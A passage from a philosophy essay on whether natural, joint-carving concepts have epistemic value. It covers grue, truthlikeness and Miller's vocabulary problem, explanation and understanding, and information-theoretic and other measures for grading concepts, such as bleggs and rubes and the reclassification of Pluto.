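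This is a good defence of the claim that naturalness isn't a basic value. Naturalness could make a belief more significant without being valuable in itself, much as a brain state can make someone happy without being valuable in itself. But Sass also suggests that significance explains these cases better than naturalness does, which is doubtful in the case of grue. Green and grue differ in projectibility and in whether there is a real property involved, and these are among the things philosophers use naturalness to explain. They don't differ in size or in the number of possibilities ruled out.

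Sass is willing to grant that a belief may need some degree of naturalness to have any epistemic value, just as a state may have to be conscious to be a happy one. A true belief with many bizarre disjuncts might then be epistemically worthless. This is a large concession for a veritist, since it means that truth alone isn't always enough to make a belief valuable.

### Closeness to the truth

The veritist can still answer the four-state argument by asking which states each belief leaves open instead of how many. The bracelet is in fact green and observed before 3000. The belief that it is green leaves open this state and one that differs only in the date of observation. The belief that it is grue leaves open the actual state and one that differs in both colour and date. So the belief that it is grue seems to leave open a state further from the truth.

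Philosophers have studied closeness of this kind under the name "truthlikeness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. The statements that there are nine and that there are nine billion are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth. Karl Popper wanted a general account of such comparisons because he thought most scientific theories turn out to be false but still wanted to say that science makes progress.

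Popper proposed that a theory gets closer to the truth if it gains true consequences without gaining false ones, or loses false consequences without losing true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can improve in this way. Suppose a theory falsely implies that there are nine planets, and we add the truth that Mars has two moons. The theory now also implies the falsehood that there are nine planets and Mars has two moons. Removing a false consequence also removes a true one. If the theory also implied that Mars has three moons and we removed this, it would lose the consequence "if there are nine planets, then Mars has three moons", which counts as true in standard logic because there aren't nine planets.

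Tichý proposed counting errors about a few basic features instead. The distance between two states is the number of features on which they differ, and one simple way to measure a belief's distance from the truth is to average over all the states it leaves open. For the bracelet, the features are colour and date:

- "It is green" leaves states with 0 errors and 1 error, so the average is 0.5.
- "It is grue" leaves states with 0 errors and 2 errors, so the average is 1.
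- Having no belief leaves all four states, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, so the average is also 1.

On this measure, the belief that the bracelet is grue is no closer to the truth than having no opinion. Not everyone accepts averaging, partly because it sometimes ranks a stronger truth below a weaker one. But any measure that penalises a belief for leaving open a more distant state will tend to favour the belief that the bracelet is green. The veritist wanted this result and can get it without using the word "natural" in the calculation.

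### Hot, minnesotan and arizonan

Miller found a serious problem with judging closeness to the truth by counting errors. Suppose tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is cold, rainy and windy, and forecast B is cold, dry and still. A is wrong only about the temperature, while B is wrong about everything, so A seems much closer to the truth.

Now imagine people who describe the weather with the word "hot" and two others. Weather is "minnesotan" if and only if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if and only if it is either both hot and windy or neither. In other words:

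minnesotan = hot if and only if rainy

arizonan = hot if and only if windy

Tomorrow's weather will be minnesotan, because it will be hot and rainy, and arizonan, because it will be hot and windy. In forecast A, the weather is cold but rainy, so it isn't minnesotan, and cold but windy, so it isn't arizonan. In forecast B, the weather is minnesotan, because it is neither hot nor rainy, and arizonan, because it is neither hot nor windy.

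| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Errors | Hot | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | 0 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Forecast A | no | yes | yes | 1 | no | no | no | 3 |
| Forecast B | no | no | no | 3 | no | yes | yes | 1 |

A now makes three errors instead of one, and B makes one instead of three, though neither the forecasts nor the weather has changed. The choice between these vocabularies doesn't affect whether a forecast is true, but it apparently affects how close the forecast comes to the truth.

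As with "grue", we can't reject the new words just because their definitions are complicated, since someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if arizonan".

Grue has the same structure as minnesotan. Of the four possible bracelets, the grue ones are those that are green if and only if people observe them before 3000. Aliens who think in terms of grue could redo the veritist's calculation with grue and the date as the basic features. The actual bracelet is grue and observed before 3000. The belief that it is green leaves open another possibility, a green bracelet not observed by then. That bracelet is neither grue nor observed before 3000, so it counts as two errors. The belief that the bracelet is grue leaves open at most one error. By the aliens' calculation, the average number of errors is 1 for green and 0.5 for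 grue, so believing that the bracelet is green is no better than having no opinion.

The veritist's calculation never mentioned naturalness, but it relied on naturalness when it treated colour and date as the features to count.

### Replies to Miller

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main replies. One is that hot, rainy and windy are real features of the world, while minnesotan and arizonan are gerrymandered, so only errors about the first three count. This restores the ranking of the forecasts, but it openly assumes that some categories carve nature at its joints.

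It also makes closeness to the truth harder to estimate. Suppose forecast C is for cold, dry and windy weather, and all we know is that it will rain tomorrow. If we should count errors in our ordinary terms, A must be closer to the truth than C, because they differ only about rain, which A predicts. But if the weather turns out hot, rainy and windy, C makes two errors in the new terms and A makes three. We therefore need some idea of where the joints are before we can compare the forecasts.

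Evidence, for example about what causes what, might help us tell which features are real. A rain gauge fills when it rains, whether the day is hot or cold, but no simple instrument seems to respond to minnesotan weather. If we still aren't certain, we could estimate a forecast's closeness to the truth by calculating it in each vocabulary and giving more weight to the vocabulary that is more likely to match the world. Goodman would presumably still ask why we count the gauge as responding to a single feature.

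Tichý replies that the two vocabularies can't express the same possibilities. In our terms, hot, rainy and windy weather is one step away from cold, rainy and windy weather. In the other terms, the supposed translations of these two states are three steps apart. If the distances between possibilities partly determine which possibilities they are, at least one of the translations must be wrong, and Miller hasn't described the same forecast in both vocabularies.

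This avoids the contradiction but has serious drawbacks. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic or with mass and momentum, and most people regard these as two versions of one theory. Tichý's reply suggests that they might be different theories. It also allows two groups of forecasters in the same weather to make what look like the same predictions but differ in how close they come to the truth. Unless one vocabulary is better than the other, neither group has chosen the wrong words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that to avoid this, realists have to say that some vocabularies carve reality at the joints.

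A veritist could instead accept that closeness to the truth is relative to a vocabulary. But then the belief about green contains more truth only by human standards, and the belief about grue could contain more by the aliens' standards. This might explain why humans prefer "green", but it wouldn't make the belief about green better for everyone.

### How much the veritist can explain

We can compare some truths without privileging any concepts. If one true statement implies another but isn't implied by it, we can say that the first contains more truth, whatever vocabulary we use. This test is enough to rank the beliefs in the examples of Affan's children and "green or a cow". But it can't rank the belief that the bracelet is green against the belief that it is grue, because neither implies the other. Any measure that ranks green higher has to give some features more weight than others, and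 Miller's example shows that the choice of features can reverse the result.

Veritists can accept this by saying that the joints of the world determine how much truth a belief contains, and that truth is still the only thing with basic epistemic value. This would bring them close to the weak version of Sider's thesis, on which it is better to believe propositions that we can state simply in joint-carving terms. They would then disagree with him only about whether the extra value belongs to truth or to naturalness.

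The strong version can't be justified by how much truth beliefs contain. It ranks the belief that the bracelet is green above even an alien's roundabout equivalent, that the bracelet is grue if and only if people observe it before 3000. These two beliefs are true in exactly the same states, so they contain the same amount of truth on a measure that depends only on those states.

Li Si's own case raises a similar problem. She is looking at the bracelet, so she already knows that someone has observed it before 3000. Whether she adds the belief that it is grue or the belief that it is green, the only state left open is the one in which it is green. Sass's worry that "grue" leaves the bracelet's properties uncertain doesn't apply to her either, as long as she combines the belief that it is grue with what she knows about when it was observed. The grue and green beliefs differ in how much truth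 they contain on their own, but they add the same information to what Li Si already knows.

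## Explanation and understanding

Even if "green" gives Li Si no information that "grue" doesn't, it may help her explain things. Suppose Zhang San drops the bracelet in long grass and can't find it. "It's hard to see because it's green" is a good explanation, while "it's hard to see because it's grue" is a poor one, even though the bracelet is both. How hard a bracelet is to find in the grass depends on whether it is green, not on whether it is grue. A green bracelet that nobody observes until 3001 isn't grue but would be just as hard to find, while a blue one that nobody observes until then is grue but would be easy to find.

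Some philosophers think good concepts are valuable because people need them to understand the world. Finocchiaro sketches an argument of this kind:

1. To understand something, a person has to grasp an explanation of it.
2. An explanation gives understanding only if its terms carve at the joints.
3. So using joint-carving concepts is part of understanding.
4. Understanding is valuable for its own sake, so fidelity shares in its value.

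Finocchiaro means both causal explanations, such as a chemist's account of why some elements react more readily than others, and non-causal ones, such as the claim that things are good because the gods love them.

### Why explanations might need joints

Hazlett (2017) argues in *Understanding and structure* that explanatory understanding requires carving nature at its joints. On his account, to understand why something is so, a person has to grasp how it is connected with what explains it. These connections couldn't exist unless the world had joints, and the person has to represent the joints to grasp the connections. Isaac Wilhelm similarly holds that explanation by its nature requires natural properties.

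Yet Hazlett rejects Sider's view that joint-carving is an aim of belief or inquiry. In his earlier paper *Limning Structure as an Epistemic Goal*, he imagines someone investigating whether Gilbert and Sullivan, counted as one scattered object, ever wore two pairs of grue trousers. The investigator succeeds by finding the true answer, however odd the question. Hazlett also denies that a belief is better just because it resembles the world more closely. If two guests wear baseball caps to Sarah's birthday party, and one cap is the same type as Sarah's, the match is not good in any way unless that guest was trying to match her.

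Hazlett therefore describes an attitude that does aim to match the joints, which he calls "theorizing". A belief is correct if it is true, but theorizing is correct only if its content is both true and joint-carving. For example, chemists who ask what a mysterious substance is want an answer such as which elements it contains. They wouldn't be satisfied to hear that it is the fourth substance they have examined since lunchtime, even if that were true. Hazlett counts theorizing correctly through one's own ability as a kind of understanding. This explains why a person who memorises *F* = *ma* for a pub quiz needn't understand it, even though it is true and its concepts are joint-carving.

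But anyone can define an attitude with an extra condition for being correct. We could define one that is correct only if its content is true and about fish, but this wouldn't make truths about fish especially valuable. Hazlett replies that theorizing really exists, because we know what it is like to fail to understand. In an example he takes from the philosopher Stephen Grimm, one person thinks a cup of coffee spilled because somebody's leg knocked the table, and another thinks a shaman cast a spell on it. At least one of them has a false belief, so the example doesn't show that understanding requires anything besides truth. The chemists are better evidence, because the answers they reject are true. A veritist could still say that those answers contain too little truth.

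Hazlett defines joint-carving properties partly by their relevance to explanation. On that definition, it isn't surprising that good explanations use them. The claim is more ambitious if joint-carving properties are the fundamental ones, as they are for Lewis and Sider, but then it faces a well-known counterexample.

### The square peg

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with a square hole and a round hole, each an inch across. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. If the peg is 15/16 of an inch wide, its diagonal is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the round hole. As long as the peg and the board are rigid, this geometry explains what happens.

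A physicist could in principle calculate every path that a square peg's particles might take, and show that none leads through the round hole. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The calculation would hide the two facts that matter, which are that the peg and board are rigid and that the peg is too big for the hole. It would also apply only to that peg, although a wooden peg and an aluminium one fail to go through for the same reason. If only the most fundamental terms carved at the joints, the worse explanation would match nature's joints more closely.

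A realist about joints can reply that nature has joints at many levels. Hazlett leaves open whether there is structure in chemistry, economics and even art criticism. Being square and being rigid are real similarities between things, and explanations in gerrymandered terms still fail. "The peg got stuck because it was square or made of cheese" is worse than "it got stuck because it was square", although both mention a property the peg has. This reply suits Finocchiaro, who applies fidelity to jade and uncles, and it fits Pérez Carballo's complaint that the concepts of physics aren't the best ones for every inquiry. It helps Sider less, since he doubts that there is always an objective answer about which non-fundamental properties are more natural.

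Particle physics may still add to our understanding of the peg. Robertson and Wilson (2024) hold in *Levels of Explanation* that explanations at different levels can enhance one another, and that complete understanding requires grasping all of them. Someone who knows how the particles in wood hold together can also explain why the peg is rigid. But why it is rigid is a different question, and a carpenter who couldn't answer it would still understand why the peg got stuck.

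One could try to say what makes an explanation good without mentioning joints, for example by requiring it to show how a thing works. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that philosophers who take this approach have hardly got beyond the slogan "some explanations show how things work" and haven't found constraints that exclude plainly inadequate explanations. The particle calculation illustrates the problem, since it shows how the peg moves in far more detail than anyone needs. Requiring natural terms might help, but it isn't enough on its own, because the calculation already uses very natural terms.

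Some good explanations also use properties that don't look natural. Hazlett considers an emperor who abdicates because a spider monkey called Noah is his favourite animal. Being the emperor's favourite animal doesn't look like a natural property, yet it explains the abdication. Hazlett answers that the explanation as a whole carves better than the fact about Noah does, since the word "because" may stand for a real relation. Hazlett thereby concedes that an explanation can work even if one of its terms carves badly. The 2017 chapter suggests a better answer, that socially constructed properties are real enough to explain things. An emperor's preferences affect what he does, whether or not biologists would classify monkeys by them.

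### Understanding without explanation

The link between understanding and explanation is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Lear reads Aristotle as holding that to have *episteme* (often translated as "knowledge") of a thing, a person must grasp its cause or explanation.

Peter Lipton argued that people can sometimes understand without explaining. One of his examples is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. Suppose heavy stones fell faster than light ones. A light stone tied to a heavy one would then slow it down, but the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. The contradiction shows that weight can't affect how fast the stones fall, but it doesn't explain why.

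Khalifa replies in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* that explanation is still the ideal, and that we should judge other kinds of understanding by how well they replicate what a good and correct explanation would provide. Newton's physics provides such an explanation for the stones. Gravity pulls harder on the heavy stone, but that stone also needs proportionally more force to accelerate. Someone who knows this seems to understand more than someone who knows only Galileo's argument. But if Lipton is right that Galileo's readers understood something, then some understanding doesn't require grasping an explanation, and the argument for fidelity covers only the best kind of understanding.

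### Useful falsehoods

In *True Enough*, Catherine Elgin argues that scientists rely on "felicitous falsehoods", which are claims they use despite knowing they aren't strictly true. The ideal gas model, a standard example, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, but the model helps people understand why halving a gas's volume at a constant temperature roughly doubles its pressure. With half the room, the molecules hit each part of the walls about twice as often. According to Pritchard's *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, Elgin concludes that if good science depends on such falsehoods, truth can't be its epistemic goal.

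This challenges truth more directly than it challenges fidelity. The false claims about gases use the concepts of molecule, volume and pressure, which seem to carve quite well. If false claims in good concepts can improve understanding, then good concepts may contribute something that true belief doesn't. Defenders of fidelity have more trouble with idealisations that introduce concepts of things that don't exist, such as a frictionless plane or a perfectly rational shopper, because it is hard to see which joints these concepts follow.

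The realist can answer that people who understand gases don't believe that molecules are points. They believe that the size of the molecules makes little difference to the pressure when the gas is thin, which is true and concerns real properties. Likewise, a frictionless plane helps someone see what gravity and slope contribute to a ball's motion. Pritchard maintains that scientists' use of idealisations is compatible with the connection between understanding and truth. Hazlett adds that if idealised models showed that understanding doesn't require truth, they would also show that knowledge doesn't require it.

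The realist's answer works best when scientists know how far a model departs from the truth. Physicists can correct the gas model for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. An economist may have no comparable way to correct for shoppers' irrationality, and so may be unable to say which true belief the model supports.

### Whether understanding has value beyond truth

Veritists can accept that understanding requires good concepts and still deny that understanding has basic value. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013, *In defense of Veritistic Value Monism*) argues that we should presume there is only one basic epistemic value, because this is the simpler theory. As Finocchiaro reports his account, understanding has epistemic value only as a means to further truths, and any other value it seems to have is either practical, because organised beliefs are useful, or psychological, because people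 enjoy a sense of closure and completeness.

A fire chief who understands why a house burned down can work out which other houses are in danger and advise builders, and she may feel satisfied that the case is closed. Ahlstrom-Vij can count all of these as benefits. But someone who blames the fire on a shaman may feel just as satisfied, so satisfaction can't explain why we think the chief does better as a knower. To explain that, the veritist has to appeal to the chief's true beliefs.

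Ahlstrom-Vij himself argues, with Grimm, in *Getting it Right* (2012) that true beliefs aren't enough. They borrow an example from Pritchard in which a fire chief tells a boy that faulty wiring burned down his house. The boy knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why it happened. Telling him more facts may not help. An experienced investigator can walk through a burnt building and see how the fire started, while an apprentice who has memorised her explanations of earlier fires cannot. The investigator eventually has to say "can't you see?" when the apprentice keeps asking why one thing led to another.

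Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm conclude that grasping how causes and effects depend on one another is a way of getting things right that can't always be reduced to true belief. They replace veritism with "accuracy monism", the view that accuracy is the only basic epistemic value and that true belief and this kind of grasp are two forms of it.

A veritist can reply that the apprentice is missing some truths. She may not know what would have happened if the wall had been brick or the door had been shut, while the investigator would know if asked. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm object that treating understanding as a readiness to form such beliefs makes it too much like perception. This isn't very convincing, because an investigator who reads burn marks at a glance seems to be doing something quite like perceiving.

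Their example also gives defenders of fidelity only limited help. If the investigator's grasp goes beyond what she can put into propositions, it may not consist of concepts. In that case it would still reflect real differences between fires, but it wouldn't have fidelity in Finocchiaro's sense, which only concepts and the beliefs they make up can have.

Jonathan Kvanvig gives another reason to think that understanding is worth more than the truths it includes. Someone who understands how the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America has many true beliefs about it, but also grasps how they fit together. Perrine (2020) points out in *On Some Arguments for Epistemic Value Pluralism* that Kvanvig traces the value of this grasp to the way it helps people meet their own standards for finding the truth. Kvanvig holds that meeting those standards is valuable as an attempt to reach the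 truth, even if the attempt fails. Veritists can agree, since they deny only that anything besides true belief has basic value.

Pritchard defends veritism differently, by denying that someone who cares about truth must want as many true beliefs as possible. *Veritic Desire* (2021) describes a mature love of truth as aiming to understand the fundamental nature of reality. In *Understanding and veritism* (2024), he imagines an expert who gives you a correct answer that makes no sense to you. You know the answer but should keep inquiring, and he thinks caring about truth leads you to do so. This seems a natural description of curiosity. But if caring about truth already includes wanting to understand how reality is organised, Sider could accept much of what Pritchard says.

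### What fidelity gets from understanding

Suppose the veritists are wrong and understanding has basic value. If joint-carving concepts are part of understanding, joint-carving could then have final value, but that value would derive from the value of understanding. This conclusion is weaker than Sider's thesis that the value of joint-carving derives from nothing else.

Even the weaker conclusion needs a further argument, because something valuable can have parts that aren't valuable for their own sake. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm make this point about knowledge, which requires belief even though mere belief isn't valuable for its own sake. Joint-carving concepts could likewise be necessary for understanding without being valuable for their own sake.

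The argument also gives no clear reason to prefer Li Si's belief that the bracelet is green when she isn't explaining anything. If she only notices the colour, she has a true belief that uses good concepts, much like the person who memorised *F* = *ma* for the quiz. Her belief could become part of an explanation later, if the bracelet falls in the grass, but until then that possibility gives it only instrumental value.

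An alien without the concept green might still be able to explain why the lost bracelet is hard to find. It could say that this is because the bracelet is grue if and only if somebody observes it before 3000. If every bracelet is either green or blue, this description picks out exactly the green ones, so the alien could correctly say which other bracelets would be hard to find. Hazlett might insist that the alien also has to represent green things as a real grouping. But if it can already answer every question about what would happen to other bracelets, it is hard to say what it has failed to understand. In that case, understanding requires people to pick out the world's real divisions, but not to have a simple concept for each one.

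## Scoring a set of concepts by what it lets a thinker learn

If the alien's concepts are good enough whenever it can answer the right questions with them, perhaps we can grade concepts by how much they help someone learn, and leave open whether the world has joints. Psychologists tried this before philosophers did. Corter and Gluck (1992) wanted to explain why people favour moderately general categories, such as "dog", over "animal" or "poodle". They proposed that the best categories make the features of things easy to predict and help people pass on information efficiently.

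### Blue eggs and red cubes

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace*, used information theory to decide when a category is worth having. The entropy of a feature, written H, measures how uncertain someone is about it. If the possibilities are equally likely, it is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle which one is actual. The mutual information between two features is how much uncertainty about one disappears when a person learns the other:

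I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about both features together.

Suppose there are 100 objects in two boxes, and each box holds 25 blue eggs and 25 red cubes. Someone picks an object at random. It is equally likely to be blue or red, so the entropy of its colour is 1 bit. It is also equally likely to be an egg or a cube, so the entropy of its shape is 1 bit. But colour and shape together have an entropy of only 1 bit, because there are two equally likely possibilities, a blue egg and a red cube.

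Now call an object "dax" if it is blue and in the first box, or red and in the second. The dax objects are 25 blue eggs and 25 red cubes, and so are the rest. Being dax and being egg-shaped can combine in four equally likely ways, so together they have an entropy of 2 bits. The two categories therefore score very differently as guides to shape:

- Colour: 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit
- Dax: 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits

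A clerk could record without error which objects are dax and which are non-dax, but someone who read that an object was dax would still have to guess its shape. The score also comes in degrees, as fidelity does for Finocchiaro. Learning that an object belongs to a category of 40 blue eggs and 10 red cubes would provide about 0.28 bits of information about its shape.

Yudkowsky applies the same test to words. Suppose we introduce "wiggin" for people with green eyes and black hair. If 20 per cent of people have green eyes, 30 per cent have black hair, and the two features are unrelated, then 6 per cent of people are wiggins. In the most efficient code, the word for something with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits long, so "wiggin" would take 4.06 bits, exactly as long as the codes for "green-eyed" and "black-haired" combined. If 15 per cent of people were wiggins, the word would take only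 2.74 bits, and anyone who saw the green eyes could make a better guess about the hair. The word could also be useful if wiggins shared something else, such as a taste for ketchup. If neither is true, Yudkowsky calls the word a lie, because introducing it suggests that these people are worth distinguishing as a group.

Yudkowsky concludes that to carve reality at its joints, we should draw boundaries around unusually dense clusters of things in a space of possible features. One reader asked how to measure distance in this space, and whether, for example, the point (2, 2, 2) is closer to (1, 1, 1) than (4, 1, 1) is. It is closer in a straight line, since the distances are about 1.7 and 3, but if we add up the differences along each dimension, both points are 3 away. Yudkowsky replied that a boundary needn't depend on a distance, and that statisticians who need one often rescale every dimension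 to have the same spread, which he admitted was ad hoc. Another reader objected that the best language wouldn't just minimise message length, because a rare message about a tiger may be urgent.

### How much a concept covers and how alike its members are

Some philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, treat concepts as labels and so hold that no set of concepts can be more correct than another. O'Madagain (2019), in *Epistemic Injustice at the Conceptual Level*, replies that biologists surely improved their concepts when they stopped classifying whales as fish. He explains the improvement with a measure he and Paul Égré developed in *Concept Utility* (2019).

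The measure starts from two things people want from a belief, that it be plausible and that it be informative. Someone who sees a bluebird lay a blue egg could conclude that all birds lay blue eggs, which would be informative but is false. They could conclude only that this bluebird laid a blue egg, which is certain but hardly worth knowing. "Bluebirds lay blue eggs" is a reasonable compromise. Égré and O'Madagain trace the compromise to two features of the concept "bluebird". Its inclusiveness is the number of things it covers, and its homogeneity is how alike those things are:

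homogeneity = number of properties the members share ÷ number of properties that can distinguish them

Suppose a garden contains six bluebirds and four assorted other birds, and an observer can check four properties: feathers, a beak, blue wings and an orange breast. Dividing the number of properties that the birds under a concept share by four gives a homogeneity score from 0 to 1. Multiplying this score by the number of birds the concept covers is a simple way to illustrate the trade-off between homogeneity and coverage.

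| Concept | Birds covered | Homogeneity | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The bluebird on the fence | 1 | 4/4 | 1 |
| Bluebird | 6 | 4/4 | 6 |
| Bird | 10 | 2/4 | 5 |
| Bird first seen on a Tuesday (three bluebirds, three others) | 6 | 2/4 | 3 |

The gerrymandered concept in the last row covers as many birds as "bluebird", but its members have less in common. O'Madagain makes the same point about the solar system. We could replace "planet", "moon", "asteroid" and "star" with four concepts that include "moon or large planet" and "asteroid or star". The new concepts would cover the same objects, but an astronomer who found ice on an asteroid would have no reason to expect it on the Sun, even though both fall under "asteroid or star".

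He also uses the measure to explain why astronomers reclassified Pluto. Its orbit is tilted by 17 degrees and full of other debris, so it was always an odd planet. But a separate category for Pluto alone would have supported no generalisations about anything else. Once astronomers found Eris and many similar bodies beyond Neptune, a new category had enough members to be useful, and removing Pluto made the remaining planets more alike. In *Pluto and the Platypus*, Slater denies that these discoveries required anyone to exclude Pluto, but also denies that the choice was arbitrary.

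In the bird example, if the garden held five bluebirds and seven other birds, "bird" would score 6 and "bluebird" only 5, although nothing about bluebirds would have changed. Someone who gave homogeneity more weight than it gets in a simple product would still prefer "bluebird". This suggests that two people could agree on all the facts about Pluto, and on both things that make a concept useful, and still classify it differently because they weigh those two things differently.

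Ordinary people seem to judge concepts in similar terms. Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Concept Appraisal*, asked people to rate concepts on eight scales, including how likely a new property of one member is to apply to the others. The ratings were consistent and predicted which generalisations people would make. But four of the scales mostly reflected how well people thought they understood the concept, and people can feel they understand a poor concept well.

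### Pérez Carballo on naturalness and epistemic worth

Epistemic utility theory offers another way to grade concepts. It assigns a value to a person's degrees of belief, and a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value. Pérez Carballo's *Good Questions* (2018) uses this framework to explain why a true botanical theory is worth more than true beliefs about the number of plants in North Dakota, even if nobody has a practical use for either.

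Accuracy alone can't explain the difference. Suppose we score a degree of belief *c* as 1 − (1 − *c*)² if the claim is true and 1 − *c*² if it is false. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that an unseen bracelet is green would score 0.96 if it is and 0.36 if it isn't, so their expected score is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that it is grue has the same expected score. The theory therefore needs another reason to give more weight to certain subjects or questions.

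Comparing people who have different concepts is harder still. Carr, in *Epistemic Expansions*, points out that the theory usually compares only belief states with the same conceptual resources, and argues for extending it. Adding up each person's scores would reward people for acquiring any concept, even grue, since each new belief about grue could earn up to a point. Averaging the scores would avoid this, but it could penalise a scientist for learning a difficult concept and being unsure how to apply it.

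In *Conceptual Evaluation*, Pérez Carballo doesn't propose a score. He has three main arguments against ranking concepts by naturalness, besides his complaint that such a ranking favours physics over psychology.

The first concerns what people need to explain. People want an explanation if three sisters win the three prizes in a raffle, but not if three strangers do. A good concept should help explain facts that call for explanation, like the sisters' win. Which facts those are seems to depend on what people already know and expect, while the naturalness of a property doesn't. So a concept could correspond to a perfectly natural property and never help explain anything that needed explaining.

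Pérez Carballo's second argument compares concepts from different fields. The concept of a metal is useful because it picks out one of Boyd's property clusters, in which free electrons make the same materials shiny, malleable and good at conducting heat and electricity. The concept of a "determined" game, a game without draws in which one player has a strategy that guarantees a win, is similarly fruitful in mathematics. It has helped mathematicians prove results about sets of numbers and connect two branches of set theory that seemed unrelated. But no causal mechanism holds mathematical properties together, so anyone who explains the value of both concepts by naturalness needs a different account of how naturalness helps in mathematics, and he knows of none.

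Mutual information is also hard to apply to mathematics. If we give every mathematical truth a probability of 1 because it couldn't have been otherwise, there is no uncertainty for a concept to reduce. We would have to measure the uncertainty of a mathematician who hasn't yet worked out the answer.

The last argument is that some good concepts don't correspond to any single property. Engineers can test the hardness of steel by pressing a ball into it or by scratching it, and the two tests can rank the same steels differently. Engineers also use "surface" in two ways. They usually treat the surface of a beam as a smooth, continuous skin, but they have to treat it as a lattice of atoms to explain how a crack begins. Pérez Carballo argues that replacing each of these concepts with two more precise ones would lose part of what makes them useful, because people move between the two meanings as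 the problem requires. Engineers who study fractures combine both descriptions of a surface in a single model.

He grants that none of these arguments is decisive and that he has no theory of his own. Still, the arguments seem strong enough to show that we can't grade concepts one at a time just by how natural the corresponding property is. They leave open a more complex view, which he mentions, that a concept is good because it corresponds to a family of suitably related natural properties. "Hardness" might meet that standard, since resistance to scratching and resistance to denting both depend on how a material holds together.

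### Boundaries drawn for convenience or kindness

These measures score concepts only by what people can learn or explain with them. Writers on blogs and forums argued at length about whether it is also reasonable to draw a concept's boundary for convenience or kindness.

In *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that categories, like national borders, are neither true nor false. He imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon's people group animals by where they live and how to hunt them, so he has no reason to change his words. He and a biologist can agree that whales breathe air, feed their young on milk and live in the sea, and there then seems to be no further fact about whales for either to get wrong. People sometimes draw untidy borders to keep the peace, and Alexander concludes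 that once everyone agrees on the facts, sparing people distress is a good reason to prefer one category boundary over another. He applies this to recognising transgender people's gender.

Zack Davis replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that people use words to infer things they haven't observed. A badly drawn category can therefore mislead someone even if nobody has said anything false. Redrawing a boundary to please somebody doesn't change which features occur together. A supporter of Davis could add that people who accept the new boundary must either make worse predictions or find another way to mark the old distinction, in which case the change has achieved less than it seemed to.

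We can calculate such a loss for the eggs and cubes. If we moved two of the red cubes into the category of blue eggs because they would be much happier there, the category would contain 50 eggs and 2 cubes. Learning whether an object belonged to it would then provide about 0.88 bits about shape instead of 1. Davis is right that the move loses information, and that the cubes' happiness does not reduce the loss. But the calculation can't show that 0.12 bits matter more than the happiness of two cubes, so Alexander could accept the figure and still move the boundary.

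O'Madagain thinks epistemic considerations should always take priority over practical ones. He gives the example of the US government trying to exclude waterboarding from the concept of torture so that nobody could accuse it of violating a United Nations convention. He argues that the purpose of a concept is to let people form beliefs, and that changing a concept affects every belief that contains it, while there are usually other ways to achieve a practical aim. This is a reason to look for another way first, but it doesn't show that a tiny loss of information is worse than a great deal of suffering when there is no other way. In a 2025 thesis, Kazankov is pessimistic about settling such conflicts by directly comparing the epistemic and moral reasons.

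The two sides disagree less about fidelity than they seem to. Kindness and convenience are practical benefits, so Alexander can agree that a kinder category is sometimes epistemically worse. In his story about Solomon, though, the king also uses his categories to make predictions. Someone who knows that an animal is a "fish" in Solomon's sense can predict that hunting it will take a boat, while someone who knows that it is a mammal can predict that it has lungs. So the biologist and the king disagree about which features are worth predicting.

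Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Disguised Queries*, the 2008 post that introduced the blue eggs and red cubes. Workers in a factory sort blue, egg-shaped "bleggs" from red, cube-shaped "rubes". Most bleggs contain vanadium and most rubes contain palladium. If a worker finds a blue egg that contains palladium, she should put it in the rube bin, because the factory sorts the objects for their metal. But if she wants to know whether it glows in the dark, she should treat it as a blegg. Once she has answered both questions, it is hard to see what more she would be asking by asking whether it was really a blegg.

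### The choice of features

Dax scored zero because we scored it on how well it predicts shape. Suppose we call an object "wug" if it is egg-shaped and in the first box, or cube-shaped and in the second. All the blue objects are eggs and all the red ones are cubes, so every dax object is wug and no other object is. Learning whether an object is dax therefore provides 1 bit about whether it is wug, while learning its colour provides none, because half of the blue objects and half of the red ones are wug.

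| Category | Information about shape | Information about being wug |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colour | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Dax | 0 bits | 1 bit |

So a gerrymandered category scores well when the features are chosen in a gerrymandered way, much as the choice of vocabulary determined which weather forecast was closer to the truth.

Counting every feature equally doesn't help. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 objects with a yes-or-no feature, nearly all of them with no pattern anyone would recognise. Colour and dax would get the same average score across all of these features. Each divides the objects into two groups of 50, so for every feature that colour predicts well there is another that dax predicts equally well.

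Égré and O'Madagain avoid this problem by assuming a fixed set of properties that the observer can perceive, and by setting grue-like properties aside. This is sensible if the aim is to explain why astronomers reclassified Pluto. But, like Loewer's restriction to scientific English, it excludes grue from the start, so their score can't explain why green is a better concept than grue. It also makes the value of a concept depend on the observer's senses, so creatures who perceived different properties might rightly prefer different concepts.

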